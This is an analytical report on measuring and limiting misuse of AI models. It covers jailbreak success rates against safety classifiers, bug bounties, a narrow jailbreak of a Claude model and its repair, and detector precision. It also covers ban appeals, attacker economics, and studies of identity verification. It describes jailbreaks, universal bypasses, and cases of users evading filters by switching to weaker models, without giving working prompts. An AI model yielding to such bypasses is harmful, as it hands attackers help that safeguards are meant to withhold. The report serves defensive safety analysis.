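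Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the invited test aimed only at universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would also have revealed a gap. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the testers obtained some harmful information, although nobody got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than six of the ten questions. They focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers at many steps. That standard is sensible for weapons but not for misuse such as writing a blackmail message, which takes only one answer.

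### What counts as one success

Published success rates can differ by a factor of thousands depending on what counts as a success. When Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-written jailbreak prompts on a model with an updated version of the filters, 4.4% got through, compared with 86% without the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5 to 19 successes per million queries from human testers. It counts only "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

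| Safeguard | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The ranking is less certain than it looks because testers found few vulnerabilities. If the production version were no better than the oldest design, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none.

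These rates also can't be used directly as s, the fraction of attempts that succeed, because one misuse attempt can be a long series of connected requests. The one vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,736 hours of testing. The same test could be described as roughly 58 attempts of 30 hours each, one of which succeeded. That gives a success rate of almost 2% for people willing to spend 30 hours, which is consistent with the rate of 5 per million queries.

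Skilled testers can do better than these programmes suggest. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in the third row. The UK government reported that every system its AI Security Institute had tested could be bypassed in some way, although the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations.

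In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Requests for help with biological misuse took about 5 hours to get through, while other harmful requests took 10 minutes. Davies put the range across providers' latest models at about 30 minutes to 5 hours. The success rate for the requests a company guards against most carefully is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for fraud or harassment, which are probably much more common.

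### When one success is shared

The at-least-one formula describes how long it takes to get a first success. The number of later successes depends mostly on how many people hear about the method and how long it keeps working.

In the example with 200,000 attempts and a p of one in a million, the expected number of successes is 0.2. But suppose one person finds a method that works half the time and posts it online. If 1,000 other people each use it ten times a day, there will be 5,000 successes a day. The total would be 5,000 if the flaw were repaired after one day and 95,000 if the repair took 19 days.

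In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. It gives a method the highest mark for "discoverability" if the method is already public, and zero if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. It also rates how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how much effort it takes to use. A method that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating overall, however widely it has spread.

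Wider access probably increases the chance that someone discovers a method of misuse and the number of people who can use it. It may also help the company find out sooner, since more honest users and researchers can report what they see. A small service with verified users has fewer people who could exploit a published method, but methods that people discover on an open service with the same model and filters may work there too.

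### How fast providers repair

The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of a repair. Nobody found a universal jailbreak before the release, despite an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours (SecurityWeek) and thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK institute and outside organisations (Quartz, 2026).

Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government restricted access to it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the method led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same code. It considered the method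 a minor jailbreak that had unlocked only routine defensive work.

These results are consistent, because the earlier testers were looking for a universal jailbreak and the Amazon researchers found a narrow one. Thousands of hours of testing that turn up no universal jailbreak can still miss narrower gaps. Reports of gaps can also be wrong. SecurityWeek reported that when another researcher announced a bypass, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only public information.

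Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the government's order, with a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The repair may have taken less time, because the company also had to wait for the government to lift the restrictions. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the company admitted the new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

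Nobody could exploit the method on Fable 5 during most of this period, because Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone. A provider that keeps its model running during a repair gives misusers more time. X took about two weeks to announce its wider block on sexualised edits by Grok, and users made millions of images in the meantime. Two cases are far too few to estimate a typical repair time. Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

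### False alarms

A provider that can't prevent all misuse can still try to detect the people responsible. But when misusers are rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags honest users.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a service's billion users, or 100,000 people, are misusers. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else produces 95,000 true alarms and about a million false ones. The detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are true, is only 8.7%.

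Now suppose the same detector monitors 100,000 verified users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is a misuser. It will produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so precision falls to about 1%. The general formula, where d is the share of misusers the detector catches and f is the share of honest users it wrongly flags, is:

**precision = d × m / (d × m + f × (1 − m))**

Precision doesn't depend on the number of users, N. It is lower on the verified service because this example assumes that misusers are ten times rarer there. Precision would be the same on both services if m were.

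N determines the amount of review work. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm, the verified service's 101 alarms take about 17 hours. The open service's 1.1 million take more than 180,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people. The verified service can check every alarm, while the open service has to automate most decisions, ignore weaker alarms or hire many reviewers.

Reviewers may also have more information to judge a request by when a service verifies its users. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic notes that whether an activity such as testing a network's defences is legitimate or an attack depends on who is doing it and with whose authorisation. A provider can ask a verified company about a suspicious project, but it has much less to check when it knows only a user's email address. Anthropic describes a similar problem in biology, where researchers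 studying a disease sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause it, so a legitimate request may look much like a harmful one.

A second automated check can greatly improve precision. If it keeps 90% of the open service's true alarms and only 1% of its false ones, about 85,500 true and 10,000 false alarms remain, and precision rises to almost 90%. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this for filters on individual conversations and found that the results of a check on the model's internal activity matched those of an external filter less closely than two external filters' results matched each other. Combining the two kinds worked best. In a month of real traffic, their low-compute first check passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, and the whole system would have blocked 0.05%.

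If each harmless query had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, an honest user who sent 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one block. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, with chemists getting far more than novelists. Either way, banning people after a single alarm would be a bad policy.

A provider can catch more misusers by making its filters more sensitive, but the filters will also flag more harmless requests from honest users. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to SecurityWeek, the model handed requests to a weaker one in at most 5% of sessions at launch. Most of the users affected were probably doing nothing wrong.

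### Appeals as evidence of mistakes

Providers seldom publish how often their bans are mistaken, but appeals give a partial indication. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
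| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Appeals rose almost exactly in line with bans, but the share that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. A single faulty detector could also have led to bans on a large group of honest users, whose accounts the company then restored together. The totals aren't enough to show which explanation is correct.

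If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, the figure would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true share is probably between the two. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, which makes the higher figure too high. But some wrongly banned users don't bother to appeal, especially if they can open a new free account in a few minutes, so the lower figure is probably too low.

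The periods also don't match perfectly, because some appeals may concern bans from the previous half-year and others may still have been open when Anthropic counted them. Appeals also come only from people the provider caught, so the figures leave out misusers like the 5,000 whom the detector misses in the example with a billion users.

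## Whether wider access draws more capable adversaries

In the examples so far, the mix of misusers has mostly stayed the same whatever the size of the service. But a service with ten times as many users might also attract a different kind of misuser, such as a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

Wider access may draw more capable adversaries because organised attackers have costs to recover. They have to learn how a system works, build tools and pay people, and a larger user base may give them more ways to earn the money back. If so, they will ignore a service until it reaches a certain size. But skilled attackers may instead pursue a useful capability wherever it is, however few people have access to it. A business service with 10,000 verified users has little to fear from skilled attackers if size attracts them, but if capability does, it may face some of the same attackers as a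 service with 100 million users.

### O'Donnell's threshold

A well-known version of the size argument concerns Apple's Macs, which for years had far less malware than Windows PCs. In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to predict when that would change.

An article on MacSurfer, an Apple news site, sets out the equation. O'Donnell assumed that every computer was worth the same amount, v, to an attacker, that every PC ran antivirus software that stopped 80% of new malware, and that no Mac ran any. If f is the share of computers that aren't Macs, malware for PCs earns (1 − 0.8)fv and malware for Macs earns (1 − f)v. The two are equal when f is 5/6, so Macs become the better target once their share passes 1/6, or about 16.7%. If antivirus software stops a fraction d of attacks, the threshold is:

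**Mac share = (1 − d) / (2 − d)**

In April 2012, malware called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs. Macs then made up only about 11% of computers, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), a column in a computing magazine. O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had become more effective than expected, which lowered the market share at which attackers should start targeting Macs. At a detection rate of 93%, roughly the worst result in a test that March, this threshold falls to 6.5%. But Macs had passed that share years earlier, so the corrected model predicts a large attack well before Flashback.

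Even so, the model is useful because its threshold depends on how well the larger rival defends itself, rather than on a fixed number of users. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) gives an example in which Windows has 85% of the market and Macs, which stop 80% of attacks, have 4%. In that example, attackers keep targeting Windows unless it stops more than 99% of attacks. Similarly, a popular chatbot with weak safeguards might keep attackers away from less popular chatbots, and improving its safeguards might send attackers to them.

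Arce objects that O'Donnell treats market share as fixed, even though users may leave a platform that attackers have made unsafe. In Arce's model, users and attackers both choose a platform, and one platform can hold three times its rival's share only if attacks on it are a ninth as likely to succeed. This objection seems less relevant to chatbots, since most users would never notice that a fraudster was using the same model.

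O'Donnell's model also leaves out the cost of learning to attack a new system. Suppose malware costs $100,000 to build and earns an average of one cent per user of the platform. The attacker needs 10 million users to break even. If a ready-made kit is on sale for $1,000, the attacker needs only 100,000. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* quotes a security specialist who blamed the scarcity of Mac malware on the lack of a market in such tools, which forced attackers to build their own. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* reports that at least one kit did go on sale, but a single seller does not contradict that explanation.

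Mac malware seems to have increased gradually, without a jump at any threshold. *Mac Malware Arrives with Market Share Gains* (Naraine, 2008) described fake security programs for Macs as early as January 2008. The antivirus company Kaspersky counted almost no instances of Apple malware in 2003 and about 250 by April 2012. In its 2014 annual report, it counted nearly 1,500 new Mac malware programs in a year, according to *Average Mac User Faced Nine Malware Threats Last Year* (MacRumors, 2014), though Macs were still a minor target.

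A bigger problem with applying the threshold to generative models is that a chatbot's users mostly aren't the attacker's potential victims, as the users of a computer system or a social network are. If ChatGPT's user base doubled, a fraudster who used it to write emails wouldn't have any more people to defraud. The attacker would need some other return on the investment, perhaps from selling access to other misusers or from hiding among more honest users. Both seem plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how either changes with the size of a service.

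### Mass and targeted attackers

Attackers who want as many victims as possible have different costs from attackers who want particular ones. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, writes an attacker's profit as:

**profit = n × Y × V − C(n)**

Here n is the number of people attacked, Y is the share of attacks that succeed, V is the average value of a success, and C(n) is the total cost. Reaching twice as many people costs twice as much in a targeted attack, which takes individual effort for each victim, but less than twice as much in a mass attack such as spam.

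Herley gives the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. At the minimum wage, that would pay for an hour's work on each of 386 people, about one for every 900,000 the spammer reached. Personalised attacks succeed more often, but not by enough to make up for reaching so few people. In one experiment, 72% of people fell for a personalised phishing email, 4.5 times the 16% who fell for a generic one.

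A targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average and must be able to recognise them in advance. Few people qualify; fewer than 2% of Americans, for example, have above-average wealth. Herley concludes that most people never experience most attacks because attacking them isn't worth the effort.

Generative models weaken this distinction because they can supply the individual effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. A fraudster who had to pay someone to write each message would probably have concentrated on wealthier victims. The studio still hired some people for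 video calls, which Claude couldn't make.

Lower costs can thus make fraud more ambitious without attracting a more capable fraudster.

### Capability without a crowd

If a model's capability is what attracts an attacker, they will seek access whenever p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance of getting the help they want, V is what that help is worth to them, and C is what they give up by trying. The number of other users doesn't appear in this condition. Checking customers' identities may raise C and lower p, but it doesn't change V.

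In another early example from the Mac, attackers were sending a spying program called SabPub to selected users in the same spring as Flashback, as ;login: reported. They needed their targets to own Macs, but the number of other Mac users didn't matter.

More recently, a Russian-speaking attacker who had broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, according to Anthropic. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. So a model can attract a determined criminal before it has any public users, though this one may have been interested partly because Claude was already famous.

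Scientists have also gone to some trouble to use Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. In a separate case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its case studies meant any harm. The number of such projects is unlikely to double whenever Claude's user base does.

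This matters for estimates of misuse on small services. The earlier example had 100 skilled misusers among 100 million users, averaging one success each. If skilled misusers were a fixed share of users, a service with 10,000 users would have 0.01 of them on average. But suppose five of the 100 would pursue the model wherever it was available. If they got into the small service and did as well there, they would have five successes, while scaling down the open service's total successes by number of users gives an estimate of only 0.02.

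However, there is little evidence so far that misusers are gaining access to Anthropic's most restricted models. Only one case of misuse in the September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that was distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Since Fable is open to the public, stronger safeguards may explain the low misuse as much as restricted access does.

### From lone operators to governments

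In 2016 and 2020, a few individuals spread most of the fake news on Twitter with little more than their own accounts and persistence. Companies and governments usually commit more resources. Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations (covert attempts to shape public opinion) and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6.

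| Operation | Who ran it | What it used besides Claude | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya, ahead of the 2027 election | One person, who also did marketing for shops | Hashtags and fake accounts on one platform | 1 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh, after the 2024 uprising | One person | Custom software, cloud storage and video channels | 3 |
| Fake news sites for six continents, from mid-2025 | A French advertising agency | About 70 websites and more than 320 X accounts | 2 |
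| Election platform for Malaysia, 2026 | A Turkish technology company | About 1,000 X accounts, voter records and census data | 2 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, 2026 | One person linked to United Arab Emirates officials | A paid network of about 300 accounts and a front charity | 3 |
| Pro-Russian news in the Central African Republic | A Russian state-directed operation | A radio station, its staff and airtime on the national broadcaster | 4 |

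The cases overlap in time, so they don't show that governments arrive only after a platform has grown large. They suggest that money and organisation matter mainly for distribution, since Claude could write articles for anyone but couldn't provide an audience. The two companies each had hundreds of accounts but got a lower rating than the lone operator in Bangladesh. The Central African operation reached the most people because it had a radio station, which investigators say the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner created in 2017. Across all nine cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content.

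### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also published unusually detailed data on hackers' skills. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts, and the researchers selected those with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic banned more than a million accounts over the same period, so the sample is a tiny fraction of the total.

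Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the person seemed to pose, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The researchers added these parts because multiplying them would have let a zero on one cancel the others. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim can still get a high score. The score measures how concerning a case is but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

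The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. People also seemed to use Claude later in their attacks. Searching for user accounts inside a hacked network became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common.

Skill was a poor guide to risk in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Its correlation with the other parts of the risk score was only 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in them. The least skilled people used about 16 methods on average, while the most skilled used about 20.

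Risk was also similar whether people used the chat window, the API or coding tools. But 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, leaving only about 170 that hadn't. The comparison doesn't show whether anonymous users are riskier than verified ones, since both groups can use all three.

The way Anthropic chose the accounts could make skill look less important than it is. Suppose investigators document a case thoroughly if the person is unusually skilled or the request is unusually dangerous. Unskilled people will then appear in the study only if they asked for something dangerous, while skilled people will appear whatever they asked for. Skill and danger could look unrelated in the study even if they go together among all misusers. The most skilled people may also be missing because Anthropic never caught them.

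Selection also makes the rise in risk harder to interpret. If the real mix of misusers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting the riskier ones, relative to the rest, for their share of documented cases to rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. That would be a very large improvement, but the published figures don't rule it out, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A higher share also doesn't necessarily mean there were more of the riskier misusers, because the share would rise if investigators documented fewer minor cases.

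### Whether skill still separates attackers

In the September report, Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Its evidence is a set of cases in which very different people achieved similar things:

- A lone political activist, working on stolen API keys in spring 2026, tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14.
- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.
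- Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, using AI agents that rebuilt their malware when security products detected it.
- A group in China's Hunan province, including two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and discovered unknown flaws in a major security product.

These cases are good evidence that investigators shouldn't assume a government is behind every sophisticated attack, but weaker evidence that skill no longer matters. The two Hunan undergraduates were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at a security company. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases, so the report would leave out amateurs who tried the same thing and failed.

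Expertise still matters for developing weapons. Anthropic found that the people who used Claude to develop weapons software already had the relevant expertise and hardware. Even so, a group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software seems to have had a test fail, and within hours it asked Claude why.

Google has also reported more serious use of AI by hackers, though the change hasn't been steady. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers were no longer using AI only to save time and were deploying malware that used it while running. The February edition (2026) again emphasised productivity gains, but in May the group described use on an industrial scale.

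Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google had found with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI's help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, identifies the attacker as a cybercriminal who planned to use the exploit widely. That plan fits Herley's model, because an exploit may be expensive to develop but costs little to reuse. However, the case doesn't show how skilled the criminal was, who could have been an amateur relying on AI for nearly everything or an expert using it to save a few weeks.

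More dangerous misuse could come from more capable people or from the same people using a better model. The difference matters because identity checks can change who gets access to a model but not what it can do for them. Guru and colleagues saw signs of both. More specialists were building attack tools, and more people with low or moderate skills were using Claude in live attacks. The researchers don't estimate how much each group contributed to the rise in risk. The models also improved during the study, so the same person could have got more help by the end of the year.

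A provider could separate the two explanations better than outsiders can. After releasing a new model, it could compare people who had tried to misuse the old one with people who had just signed up. If risk rose by the same amount in both groups, the better model would probably be the cause. If it rose mainly among the newcomers, the service was probably attracting more dangerous people. But many people the provider had banned would return under new accounts, and it would have to recognise them to avoid counting them as newcomers.

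## Whether being identifiable deters misuse

Deterrence means that a person who still has access to a model chooses not to misuse it because someone knows who they are, which lowers m or a in the formula. An identity check can also reduce misuse without deterring anyone, by driving people away or keeping banned users out.

Most of the evidence comes from forums, wikis and petition sites, and it concerns insults and vandalism more than fraud or hacking. It is also hard to interpret, because a new identity rule usually changes what the operator knows, what other users can see, how much effort it takes to join, and who joins, all at once.

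### When the operator knows who is posting

In July 2007, South Korea began requiring people to verify their identity before posting on websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day. The sites checked national registration numbers but could still display nicknames, so the operator and the police could identify a poster even when other users could not. Online libel carried a sentence of up to three years in prison.

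Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared two discussion forums that the law covered. One displayed nicknames, and the other displayed real names before and after the law. On the nickname forum, the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after it. In the same period of 2006, the share had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On the real-name forum, the share barely changed.

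The apparent deterrent effect depends on a comparison with 2006, which is shaky because the paper's tables give different post counts for that year. With the post counts from another table, the share would have fallen from 8.3% to 6.5% in 2006, about as steeply as it did in 2007.

Cho and Kim also followed individuals. Of the people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31.7% swore again in the month after, compared with 30.2% the previous year. The groups contained only 199 and 378 people, so Cho and Kim could have missed a fall of about six percentage points, but there is no sign of a large fall.

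The paper reports that people who posted once a month stopped swearing, while heavy users swore more. But its regression compares each group with the average person who swore in 2006, not with people who posted equally often. Someone who posts once a month has few chances to swear again, with or without a law, so the difference between the groups may have little to do with deterrence.

Most large Korean sites had also verified their members' identities at sign-up before the law required it, and existing members didn't have to do anything more. The law therefore gave operators hardly any new information about those members, though it may have changed what the members believed about being caught. Poynter (2012) reports that the country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%.

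South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law requiring real names online on 23 August 2012. The judges found no proof that it had reduced libel or false rumours, and thought it discouraged dissent (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). They accepted the law's aim as legitimate but held that less restrictive measures could achieve it (CYRILLA, *Identity Verification System on Internet*). Some Koreans had moved to foreign services such as Twitter, so any improvement on Korean sites may partly have come from abuse moving elsewhere. Hackers had also leaked millions of people's personal data from sites that followed the law.

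In 2021 the court struck down a similar identity rule for election campaigns by six votes to three, according to Open Net Korea, the campaign group that brought the case. But it later upheld identity checks on public institutions' message boards by five to four, Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

China's real-name rule of June 2017 provides some evidence about people with a more practical motive. Li and Hui examined more than 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums and found that the rule reduced piracy only very briefly, and that piracy increased in the long run. The effect may have been brief because pirates stopped worrying when they saw that nobody was using the information against them, but that wouldn't explain why piracy rose above its old level.

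Verification seems to have worked better on a Chinese investment site. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two such sites that introduced verification at different times and finds that information on one improved relative to the other. People who give investment tips may worry more about their reputation, or about punishment for spreading false rumours, than people who share pirated files do.

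### The effect of a small obstacle

Requiring an account can reduce abuse even when the operator learns almost nothing about the person. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that began requiring an account to edit, though anyone could still join under an invented name. They compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after, allowing for the wiki's existing trend.

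| Per week on a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| People contributing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The share of edits that someone undid fell from about 6.7% to 2.4%, so the rule reduced bad edits proportionally more than it reduced editing overall. But it also prevented about six good edits for every bad one. The rise in new contributors is doubtful because it is no longer statistically significant when the largest wikis are excluded.

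Fear of exposure probably doesn't explain the fall in bad edits, since an invented username identifies nobody. More likely, vandals acting on a whim didn't think creating an account was worth the effort. Requiring users to log in to a chatbot might deter casual misusers for the same reason, along with many people who have honest questions.

People who already had accounts also made about 55% fewer bad edits and about 37% fewer good ones, even though the rule didn't make them any more identifiable. Hill and Shaw think this happened because regular members had been responding to edits by unregistered visitors. Whatever the reason, the drop among account holders means that a fall in abuse after a new identity rule isn't enough to establish deterrence.

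The study had no control group. The wikis' administrators were involved in the decision, and if they acted when vandalism was unusually bad, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Bad edits fell on 102 wikis but rose on 33.

### Durable pseudonyms and real names

A person can be accountable under a false name if they have a reason to keep it. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, separate three properties of an online identity:

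- *Traceability* means that someone, such as the operator or the police, can link what a user writes to a real person.
- *Durability* means that the identity is hard to replace, so a bad reputation stays with its owner.
- *Connectedness* means that what a user writes can reach their family, friends or colleagues.

A durable pseudonym has the second property without the third. In December 2013, the news site Huffington Post moved from easily replaced pseudonyms to durable ones by requiring commenters to verify their accounts through Facebook, though they could still comment under another name. In June 2014, it switched to Facebook's own comment system, which displayed their Facebook names and pictures.

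Moore and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments and gave each a score for "cognitive complexity". The score rises with long words and words such as "because" and "perhaps", and falls with words such as "absolutely". The researchers use the score as a proxy for reasoned argument. It doesn't measure abuse, since a carefully argued comment can still be cruel.

Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, the average score rose by 0.24. For comparison, earlier research found a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. The score fell when Facebook names appeared. Moore and colleagues suggest that people had started writing for their friends instead of strangers who might disagree.

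So the same people seem to have argued better under durable pseudonyms than under their real names, but their surroundings changed too. The first rule removed many fake accounts, and people may write more thoughtfully when fewer trolls reply to them. Moderation may also have changed. After the second rule, the researchers could follow only 8,805 people, all of whom had already been using their Facebook picture on the site, so the switch to real names changed the least for them.

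According to notes on the blog snurb.info from a conference talk about the project, the total amount of offensive language fell. But the number of people commenting also fell sharply, so this doesn't necessarily mean that each person became more polite.

Some people are more aggressive under their own names. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on the German site openPetition. The site asked signers for their real names and addresses but let them hide their names from the public, and 29% of commenters did. The researchers counted insults, swearwords and expressions of disgust using a list of 1,481 words.

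Commenters who showed their names used slightly more aggressive words than those who hid them, even on the same petition. Forty comments contained about 15 aggressive words on average, and the difference was very roughly one word. It was larger on controversial petitions and among people who wrote about fairness. Rost and colleagues argue that these commenters saw themselves as defending a moral principle, so they had no reason to feel ashamed, and that a real name made their criticism more credible.

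This study can't establish that showing a name causes aggression, because people chose whether to show theirs. Angrier people may have been more willing to sign publicly. The word list also scores "I hate" directed at a government policy much like an insult to a person, and only 4% of the petitions targeted an individual. Above all, the site had asked both groups for their names, so the study compares people known to the public with people known only to the operator.

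### Reconciling the results

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of identifiability.

| Change | What the operator learned | What other users saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean law, nickname forum | Little about existing members | Still a nickname | Less swearing overall, but no clear change in the same people |
| Accounts required on wikis | A username, possibly invented | The username | Far fewer bad edits and fewer good ones |
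| Facebook authentication at Huffington Post | A Facebook account | Usually still a pseudonym | Better-argued comments |
| Facebook names at Huffington Post | Little more | A Facebook name and picture | Less well-argued comments |
| Showing a name on openPetition | Nothing more | A real name | Slightly more aggression |

None of these isolates the effect of making an anonymous user identifiable to the operator, which is the change that matters most for an AI provider.

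The kind of user probably matters too. A small obstacle will stop someone who is only mildly interested. Someone with a reputation to protect may behave better under a durable pseudonym, but a person who opens a new account for each attack has none to lose. Motive explains some of the remaining differences. People who are ashamed of their actions have a reason to hide, unlike people who think they are in the right. A pirate or fraudster may be moved by neither shame nor principle and consider only whether anyone will take action against them.

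### What remains in a private conversation

A private chat has no audience, so users have little public shame to fear, and the openPetition result is a poor guide to chatbots. A user's social connections matter only if the conversation leaks or the user shares it.

Some proposals for social networks don't transfer to generative models either. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins, 2025) proposes that governments require private identity checks for accounts with a large enough audience, while small accounts stay pseudonymous. A chatbot user planning a cyberattack has no audience, so a rule based on reach would never apply to them. A comparable rule for AI would have to depend on what the model can do for the user.

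A provider can deter some people from misuse without knowing their names, even if their accounts carry no reputation. Someone who has built up months of saved conversations and projects under one account would lose them if the provider banned it. This doesn't deter someone using a throwaway account.

A lawsuit or a police report requires traceability. If d is the chance that the provider detects the misuse and acts on it, B is what a ban costs the user, i is the chance that the authorities can identify them, and L is what legal action would cost them, then:

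**expected penalty = d × (B + i × L)**

Suppose the chance of detecting misuse, d, is 10%, a ban costs the user the equivalent of $20, and legal action costs them $20,000. If the authorities have a 1% chance of identifying an anonymous user, the expected penalty is $22. If they have a 90% chance of identifying a verified user, it is about $1,800. Someone who hopes to gain $100 would be deterred only if verified, while someone who hopes to gain $5,000 would go ahead either way.

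Being identifiable adds little deterrence if detection is poor. If d falls to 0.1%, the verified user's expected penalty is only $18, less than the anonymous user's in the first example. Verifying with someone else's documents also brings i back down. Many kinds of prohibited help are legal to ask for, and in those cases L may be close to zero and a ban is the only penalty.

Deterrence depends on what users believe these numbers to be. A provider that verifies every user's identity but never mentions its reports to the police may deter hardly anyone. If it advertises these reports, it may deter people it wouldn't have reported, including honest users with embarrassing medical or legal questions. Those users may have more to fear from the identity check than from a report if the provider's records leak.

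### Evidence from AI services

There is very little direct evidence that being identifiable deters people from misusing AI services. No major provider seems to have published the number of misuse attempts per user for people with and without accounts, or for free and paying customers. X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users, but too much else may have changed that week to isolate the effect of identifiability.

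The later study of Grok offers slightly more evidence about whether publicity deters misuse. The 839 people who obtained intimate images had asked for them in public, so publicity didn't deter them, although many of their accounts may not have carried real names. Nobody knows how many other people were deterred.

Even if a provider published misuse rates for logged-in and logged-out users, a simple comparison could mislead. People planning misuse may deliberately log out, which would make anonymity look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's extra topic limits for logged-out users could have discouraged attempts or produced more recorded refusals. Paying customers tend to use a service more, so they might make more prohibited requests per person even if a smaller share of them were misusers.

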